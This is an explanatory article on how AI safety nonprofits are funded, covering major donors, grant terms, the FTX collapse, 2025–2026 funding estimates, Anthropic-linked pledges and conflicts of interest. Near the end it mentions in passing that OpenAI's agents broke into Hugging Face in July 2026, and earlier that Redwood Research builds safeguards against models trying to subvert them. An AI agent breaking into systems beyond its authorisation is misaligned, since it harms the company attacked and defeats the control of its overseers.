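# Philanthropic funding for AI safety nonprofits: who gives, how grants are decided, and why new organisations struggle to raise money

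## How AI safety nonprofits came to depend on a few donors

AI safety nonprofits are charities, think tanks and university centres that work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the loss of human control over AI systems or their use in making biological weapons. Few of them sell anything, so they depend on grants. For most of the past decade, the largest share of that money has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

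### What the organisations do

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's history and culture, distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics, which studies bias, discrimination and the transparency of automated decisions. People in both fields are concerned with privacy, deception and the independent auditing of AI companies, but AI safety concentrates on catastrophic and extinction-level outcomes and leans towards technical research. Estimates of "AI safety funding" usually leave out AI ethics.

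Some of the nonprofits do research. Redwood Research designs safety procedures meant to work even when an AI model tries to subvert them, and Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and model trends that companies have little commercial reason to release. Others work on policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for governments, and large think tanks such as RAND take grants for AI projects alongside much other work. A third group trains people, which insiders call field-building. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and by its own count 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in the field. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people through online courses. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists all of these organisations as grantees.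 AI companies also employ safety researchers, but pay them out of revenue and investment.

### One grant from first contact to renewal

Three hypothetical researchers want to found an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they expect to spend $50,000 a month. They first look for a *funder*, which is any body that decides on or organises grants. The money belongs to a *donor*, a person or foundation that is often separate from the funder. Good Ventures is a donor. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a funder that looks for projects worth supporting and recommends them to Good Ventures. Because Good Ventures makes the final decision, Coefficient Giving is also a *donor adviser*.

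The founders might answer an *open call*, a published invitation to apply. Or they might know a *regrantor*, an individual who uses their own judgement to spend a budget provided by a donor or platform. Suppose a regrantor sends them $50,000 within a fortnight, enough for one month. Because they have not yet registered a charity, the grant goes to a *fiscal sponsor*, an existing charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status.

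Once founders have a first result, they apply for a *seed grant*, the first substantial sum that lets a new organisation hire and operate. A *grantmaker*, the person who investigates projects and recommends or approves grants, reads the plan, questions the founders and calls people who have worked with them. The grantmaker then judges whether each dollar is likely to do enough good to clear the *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. The grantmaker also considers *counterfactual funding*, the money the project would have received from others if this funder had declined. If another donor would have covered the whole budget, the grant frees that donor's money for something else and adds little to the project.

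Suppose the founders get $400,000 as *general support*, which they can spend on anything within their mission, rather than as a grant tied to one named project. If they spend $50,000 a month, their *runway*, the time they can operate on the cash they hold, is eight months. If the funder needs three months to decide on a renewal, they must apply by the end of the fifth month and have some progress to show from the first grant by then. Hiring a fourth person would shorten the runway.

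### The first donors and the arrival of Open Philanthropy

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. It originally aimed to speed up the creation of human-level AI, but turned to the dangers in 2005 after its staff concluded that a system more capable than people might do enormous harm. A small group of private donors paid for the early work, and according to Campos and Schiff the lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and Thiel became that company's first investor. Thiel was therefore paying both for warnings about the technology and for an attempt to build it, and later donors did the same on a larger scale.

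In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Musk and Thiel also backed OpenAI, then entirely a nonprofit. The lasting change came from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Holden Karnofsky had started its programme on AI risk in 2016. By 2023 that programme had made $330 million in grants, and Open Philanthropy had become the field's main funder.

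The money paid for training for young researchers, fellowships, conferences, academic laboratories and independent researchers. It also kept MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute going and funded a series of new organisations. Campos and Schiff write that the importance of this funding is hard to overstate, and that it let one funder express its strategic preferences through nearly every channel the field had.

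Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard such preferences can be to assess. Critics inside the movement argued that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI development, increasing the risk. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant had little effect on the pace of progress and may have bought some influence over safety. Nobody can rerun history to settle the dispute. Campos and Schiff think this problem applies across the field, because an extinction-level event leaves no record of past cases to learn from and funders must rely on indirect indicators.

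Other funders existed, but not all of them were independent sources of money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, got about 40 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who applied to both was partly asking the same donor twice. Cryptocurrency donors made some very large single gifts in 2021, including $15.6 million to MIRI from an anonymous donor and about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute.

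Rough estimates put spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only donors from the effective altruism movement. Estimates for 2020 range from $10 million to $50 million, which shows how uncertain these numbers are. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is too large to take at face value as growth, since the 2023 figure covers only three funds and a narrow definition of research, and the 2024 figure is inferred from a round ratio.

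### An elite movement with close ties

The donors, the researchers and many of the grantmakers came from the same circles, which Campos and Schiff describe as two overlapping communities. The rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong, and they value quantitative reasoning and a willingness to follow uncomfortable arguments. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar or per working hour, and they came to dominate AI safety philanthropy from the mid-2010s. Campos and Schiff call the result an elite-led project, in contrast with the climate and animal welfare movements, whose founders framed their causes early on as social problems in which ordinary people had a part. AI risk was first treated as a technical problem for specialists, which left little for the public to do and gave fundraisers little reason to look beyond a few wealthy supporters.

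Campos and Schiff also cite a sharper criticism by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who in 2023 called AI safety a "near-monoculture". They trace this partly to the rationalists' influence. Yet their chapter also documents deep disagreements within the movement over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or add to it, and over whether to seek a pause in AI development. People in the movement seem to share backgrounds, vocabulary and ways of arguing more than conclusions. That kind of similarity may be what matters for funding, because a grantmaker who shares an applicant's assumptions needs less persuading.

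The ties extend to the AI companies. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison with environmental campaigners who are close friends with oil executives, and warn that such friendships may make core organisations reluctant to fund anything too hostile to the industry. They describe this as a potential conflict of interest and do not document any grant refused for that reason. They based their history on published sources, without interviewing anyone or counting who knows whom, and they call for further research, including interviews.

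Their account also helps explain why funders came to rely so heavily on personal knowledge. The field had no degree courses, no credentials and few proven successes when the money arrived, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility. Grantmakers with strong machine-learning skills were hard to hire and keep, which limited how many proposals a funder could assess in depth.

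### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022, seemed to be a second donor on the scale of Good Ventures. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it gave to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its first public update, the fund said its main objective for the year was "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", chiefly regranting and an open call. It set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to use over a six-month trial, and by the time of the update they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Between February and August 2022, the fund gave or promised roughly $32 million to AI safety, one of its several areas of interest.

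The fund lasted nine months. In November 2022, as FTX was going bankrupt, the fund's team resigned in an open letter, regretting that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Organisations that had hired staff or signed leases because they were promised grants could no longer count on receiving them. Those that had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankruptcy court can order the return of payments made shortly before a company fails. Some grantees were still waiting for promised money and others were trying to repay grants before being ordered to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

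The damage spread to organisations that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on AI, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. Its capital had shrunk because Meta's share price had fallen, and it now faced requests from projects that the Future Fund would have covered. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited those projects to apply, but said it would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to rise.

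To decide how far to raise the bar, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these programmes over the previous 18 months and asked which they would make again under a tighter budget. They estimated that 40 to 70 percent of the grants, measured in dollars, would have cleared the new bar, with a best guess of 55 percent. Open Philanthropy stressed that the rest had not been bad grants, and it expected its total spending in these areas to hold steady or grow. But the number of good projects looking for money had grown faster than the money available, so a project could have won a grant in early 2022 and a project of the same quality could have been turned down in 2023.

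### Good Ventures narrows its giving

The dependence became clear in a different way in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" even though it was not short of money. These made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Good Ventures made the decision itself, bypassing Open Philanthropy's staff, and said that it did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It explained that its leaders had spread their time and energy over too many causes.

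Moskovitz went further in an online discussion of the announcement, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He wrote that he felt responsible for what his money paid for, that defending grants he had little conviction in took his attention and caused him stress, and that he preferred to leave some value unrealised. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. The areas affected included research on whether AI systems could have morally relevant experiences ("digital minds") and support for the rationalist community. He hoped that other donors would fund them. When FTX appeared, he had thought there would soon be a plurality of donors, and after it collapsed he was again preoccupied with the lack of one.

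Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, was his main critic there. Habryka argued that the new policy amounted to a blacklist of methods and associations, because it excluded groups like his even when their work bore directly on AI risk. He also blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of alternatives, saying it had refused to fund his attempts to build new grant programmes for other donors and had discouraged him from pursuing them. Another participant replied that Tallinn was already willing to pay for those programmes, and that Open Philanthropy's money would have made them less independent. Habryka had lost funding, so he was not a neutral party, but Moskovitz conceded that the field had lost valuable time it could have used to diversify its funding, and accepted much of the responsibility.

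Cutting less than 5 percent of a donor's giving can remove most of a recipient programme's budget. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding*, a contributor from the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including its studies of farmed insects and shrimp. Another foundation agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026. The contributor believed the cut had also cost the organisation significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds and, case by case, right-of-centre AI policy, both of which it had avoided.

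### From one donor's adviser to many donors' adviser

Open Philanthropy had by then changed direction. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes how it spent its first decade learning to deploy Good Ventures' billions, then turned towards helping other funders. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, with the stated aim of making it "as easy as possible" for donors to find and fund good opportunities (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The accompanying press release put the total it had directed since 2014, across all causes, at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

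Almost seven weeks before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy explained why AI safety in particular needed more donors. It and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, so its blind spots became the field's. It admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety funding, and was glad that a separate fund had been active there first. Policy groups had a further reason to want a variety of donors, because the source of their money affects how politicians receive them. A conservative think tank benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. Many grantees also wanted no single donor to supply more than half their budget. An organisation with this limit can accept only about one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere.

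In an article written to attract clients, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually offer outside donors AI safety opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the field. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. New donors who follow its recommendations make a grantee less vulnerable if the couple behind Good Ventures change their minds, but largely the same grantmakers still choose the projects. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently, and Coefficient Giving welcomed them for that reason. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's recommendations over the previous two years, mostly to global health rather than AI safety.

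## What grant records show about who gives and how much

Thirteen funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund, itself one of the thirteen funders, runs a website where projects publish proposals and donors fund them publicly. It gathers its figures from grant databases, announcements, job advertisements and private messages, and describes many of the figures as best guesses.

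Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, 72 percent of that year's total, and is expected to give $1 billion in 2026, 54 percent of the total. The 2026 figures vary greatly in reliability because some consist mostly of grants already made, while others are targets that a funder may miss. The table gives the basis for each one. Amounts are in millions of dollars, staff means full-time equivalents working on AI safety, and a dash means Manifund has no figure.

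| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | Its own forecast, with most of the year gone |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | Manifund's estimate; no grant list yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | Upper limit for all its causes |
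| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 12 | Fundraising plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 | Main round only, after recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | 1 | Private message to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 | Projection from grants to 1 November |
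| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | 2 | Multi-year pledge divided by its length |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | Projection from grants to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | Mostly cash left by its predecessor |

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, and 43 of the 119 people who handle its grants are on teams focused on AI. Manifund counts 75 AI staff by including a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it depends entirely on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

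The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not named the recipients by 1 November. Some of that money will probably go to biosecurity and other work that a narrow count of AI safety funding would exclude. Across all its programmes, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report by the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, cited by Manifund.

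Longview Philanthropy, like Coefficient Giving, advises donors. It designs giving plans for wealthy people and runs private funds for those who give more than $100,000. These funds cover AI, nuclear weapons and the possible sentience of digital minds. Longview reports on them only to their donors, which lets it support confidential or unusually risky projects but leaves outsiders with few records to check. Its one public fund, which it is now closing, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $700 each.

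Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, is interested in the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that limit also covers animal welfare and a programme on reason and democracy. The Astralis Foundation, with branches in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. In a job advertisement in August, it said that it had "mobilised" more than $60 million in 2026, planned to reach $100 million by the end of the year, and aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The 2027 goal suggests that Astralis does not expect to pay out everything it raises in 2026 within the year.

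The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both ask panels of part-time evaluators how to divide their donors' money. Jaan Tallinn's priorities shape the first fund and include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Oliver Habryka, who had criticised Good Ventures for withdrawing from his part of the field, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but had published no results by 1 November.

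AISTOF has roughly one full-time employee, its founder JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager. It pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund's estimate of $40 million for AISTOF in 2026 comes from a private message, while Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists $25 million. Only 9 percent of AISTOF's total in Trace is identifiable grants, and the rest is estimated as a lump sum. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, although much of its wider AI portfolio aims to make AI more capable or more useful.

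At the small end, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them in 2026. Most were "rapid grants", which averaged about $3,000. Another 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, helped people change careers. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin supports individuals and early-stage organisations with money from the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years. Manifund distributed $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025, partly through regrantors.

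The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017. EA Funds, which ran the older fund, closed it in August 2026. Its outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The fund had already shrunk, from between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million a year, to 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025. Of the $3.7 million it had left, about $2.8 million was for people who had already applied, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start the new fund. The Transformative AI Fund also backs individuals, new organisations and new projects, usually with $10,000 to $150,000, but had not published any grants by 1 November.

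Five funders in the table report both the number and the dollar value of their 2025 grants: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they list 511 grants or funded projects. Coefficient Giving made 45 percent of these, averaging $1.8 million each. Manifund made 28 percent, averaging about $41,000 each, but provided only about 1 percent of the money in the whole table. A small funder can therefore matter a great deal to people starting out, even if its closure would barely change the field's total funding.

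### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025.

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time helping to create organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also reports that funding for technical research alone grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. By September, Berger's colleagues were arguing for moving faster because they thought very powerful AI might arrive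 within a few years. They also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use the money.

Much of the growth comes from very large grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its commitments include $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These three total about $300 million, close to a third of what it expected to commit to AI in 2026. The recipients will spend some of this money in later years, so their annual budgets will grow by less than the yearly totals suggest. Tripling the total also does not necessarily triple a small new organisation's chance of getting a grant. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work and it expects to keep refusing many good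 proposals.

### Why one funder can have several correct totals

Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 funding at $351 million, while Manifund puts it at $409 million, because the two figures count different grants. Manifund added up two public lists of grants. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million, and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund lists 43, worth $85 million, which are not limited to AI. Coefficient Giving's figure covers technical safety, security and field-building, and apparently leaves out policy grants.

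If the two totals differed only in scope, the public list for the AI fund would come to at least $351 million. It comes to $27 million less, so some grants must be missing from it or filed elsewhere. The list also has only 189 grants for the whole AI fund, although Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone reported more than 200 in 2025. Manifund also found that several of the largest 2026 grants, including the one to Resolution, were absent from the public database. The $409 million total therefore includes some work on other risks but omits unpublished grants.

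The totals also depend on the date of the search. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Manifund's sum would have come to about $421 million if done in mid-September.

Totals for all causes are harder still to reconcile. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Roughly half of that is allocated to charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. But Coefficient Giving also expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, so these amounts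 add up to more than the total. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and some figures probably count multi-year commitments while others count money given in 2026.

Other funders' published totals also vary. Longview has put its 2025 giving at more than $50 million, more than $60 million and more than $75 million in different places, and the highest figure includes its work on nuclear weapons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, but its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million as the amount it expected donors to distribute. For 2023, the two rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $42.3 million, while its homepage gives $33 million. The higher total includes $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised and that Tallinn asked the fund to include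 in its announcement. Subtracting this amount removes almost all of the difference.

Some recommended grants may also never be paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $64.58 million in recommendations on 30 September 2026 and cut the total to $63.13 million within about two weeks. During that time, it withdrew one researcher's grant because of his public statements.

### How far to trust the concentration figures

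Coefficient Giving's 72 percent share for 2025 changes little under different assumptions. It falls to 69 percent using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million, and to 70 percent using Longview's highest figure. Astralis has no 2025 entry, but it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding $30 million for Astralis in 2025 would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 69 percent.

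The fall to 54 percent in 2026 is much less certain, because it depends mainly on the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Coefficient Giving's share would be 68 percent if the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants do not count as AI safety and Longview gives $75 million instead of $200 million. The field would then be almost as concentrated as in 2025.

Funders can give more or less than they announce. In eleven rounds between 2019 and 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund never gave less than the range it had announced, and in early 2023 it gave $21 million after estimating $10 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year for AI safety. It seems never to have given that money, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

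Some money appears in the table twice. When Coefficient Giving makes a grant to BlueDot and BlueDot makes smaller grants to individuals, both organisations may record the same dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund's remaining cash is counted both as its own giving and as part of the Lightcone Commons round, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund does not expect this double counting to change the overall picture. The amounts support this, since BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together make up about 1 percent of expected 2026 giving.

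The table also leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute published eight grants for 2025 totalling $7.08 million, more than Manifund gave that year. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth over $1 million, mostly for testing AI models and coordinating policy groups. Companies and governments also pay for research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from contributors including AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed to give British research computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, which may be very useful to researchers but cannot pay salaries.

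Some philanthropic funding for AI goes to work other than safety. The Packard Foundation gave $2.3 million to Humanity AI, a five-year coalition of US foundations. Packard describes the coalition's purpose as giving civil society more influence over how people develop and use AI so that the technology benefits society. That is closer to AI ethics and democratic participation than to preventing catastrophic risks, so counting all of the coalition's money as AI safety funding would make the field look less dependent on Coefficient Giving than it is.

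### Counting donors instead of funders

At least two of the thirteen funders listed share a major donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's budget, and in 2026 Moskovitz also became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of the $63.13 million that the fund recommended in its main round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, when the fund recommended $34.33 million, so nearly all of the growth comes from Moskovitz.

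Moskovitz also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons and $10 million over its first year if the round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much. The offers announced at the launch totalled about $24 million. Lightcone Commons later expected to distribute about $45 million but no longer published how much each donor was giving, so Moskovitz's final share is unknown.

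Adding his Survival and Flourishing Fund money and the first $5 million for Lightcone Commons to Coefficient Giving's total raises its share of expected 2026 giving from 54 to about 56 percent. This slightly overstates Moskovitz and Tuna's share, since Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money. It raised more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, but that was for all its causes. In the 2025 figures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for 78 percent of giving, nearly all of it from Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn.

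The change matters more to individual applicants than to the total amount given. An organisation that Coefficient Giving has turned down can still apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where different people will judge its proposal. But 46 percent of the money in that fund's latest main round came from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. The field is therefore not much less dependent on him than before, because applicants would lose money in both places if his fortune shrank or he lost interest in AI.

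Recipients' announcements can hide this kind of overlap. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. The center is itself a grantee of Coefficient Giving. The AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI describes its funding as diversified, and support from five funders that decide separately is safer than support from one. But it does not say how much each supporter gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether a single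 donor provides more than half of its budget.

### Money expected from Anthropic's founders and staff

Manifund's table does not include the largest possible addition to these figures, a pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. By November, Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, valued the same pledge at $112 billion. The pledge nearly tripled in value in eight months because Anthropic's valuation rose, and it could lose value just as quickly.

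Anthropic employees may also give large sums. The company matches their gifts of shares with its own shares and works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants to charities later. A donor can therefore give up the money permanently long before any nonprofit receives it. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

In October, Anthropic separately promised 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the November valuation. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* contains few details of whom the fund would support. Anthropic gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund could support. It ruled out lobbying and political donations, and did not promise money to AI safety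 nonprofits.

In the best-known forecast of this giving, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10 percent of that each year would come to $37 billion, twenty times what Manifund's thirteen funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But Ransohoff's estimate covers every cause, and charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. The pledges don't specify what share will go to AI safety, but 5 percent of the $37 billion would be enough to double the field's 2026 funding.

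How quickly donors will give is just as uncertain. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving, which hopes to advise some of these donors, had "basically no idea" what to expect, because the Anthropic donors are separate individuals.

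Still, the prospect of this money is already affecting grants, since it is one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for expanding. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that individuals also have reason to give early, because a dollar does more good now than it will once a cause has much more money. The argument is sound if the money comes. If it doesn't, organisations that grew in expectation of it will have to find other donors or shrink, as others did after FTX collapsed. Unlike in the FTX case, Kaufman notes, a bankruptcy court would have no reason to take back gifts of honestly earned shares.

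### The conflict of interest

Many AI safety nonprofits test, criticise or try to regulate AI companies, and critics doubt that people who own shares in those companies will fund this work impartially. A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would favour charities that suit its interests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would see little of the money from Anthropic's shares. That suspicion is a prediction, and Elmore's accusation is hard to test because a grantmaker might also reject her group out of sincere doubt about its strategy.

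The difficulty is more concrete for organisations that review companies' safety claims. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's AI programme and now works at Anthropic, led work on the policy and has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares might still know that a harsh report could upset future donors.

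TNW raises a different objection, which would apply even if every donor were impartial. If the next wave of funding comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in AI valuations would cut the budgets of the organisations that examine AI companies. Redwood Research does this kind of work, and one of its scientists helped to investigate when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though that money came largely from a Facebook fortune. TNW adds that scrutiny would be most needed just when valuations fell. This is less obvious, since a crash caused by disappointing technology might make the risks less urgent, while one caused by a serious accident would make them more urgent.

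Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to separate their giving from their investments. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle. By November 2025 it was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that the move was meant to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and that any large return would go back into philanthropy. Neither they nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI. The couple can no longer profit personally from the Anthropic stake, but the money available for their philanthropy still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

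Coefficient Giving went further on 22 October 2026 with a new policy. When it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies to advance their goals, they will by default donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will get any profits. Coefficient Giving wants to make policy grants without a financial interest in the companies those policies would affect. The arrangement removes that interest while still allowing such investments, which Coefficient Giving expects to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy does not address friendships between grantmakers and company staff, or the interests of outside donors who hold Anthropic shares and take Coefficient Giving's advice.

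Berger answered the suspicion by saying that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Groups that want to restrict the industry can also turn to Tallinn, who openly favours limits on AI development, although he too invested in Anthropic in 2021.

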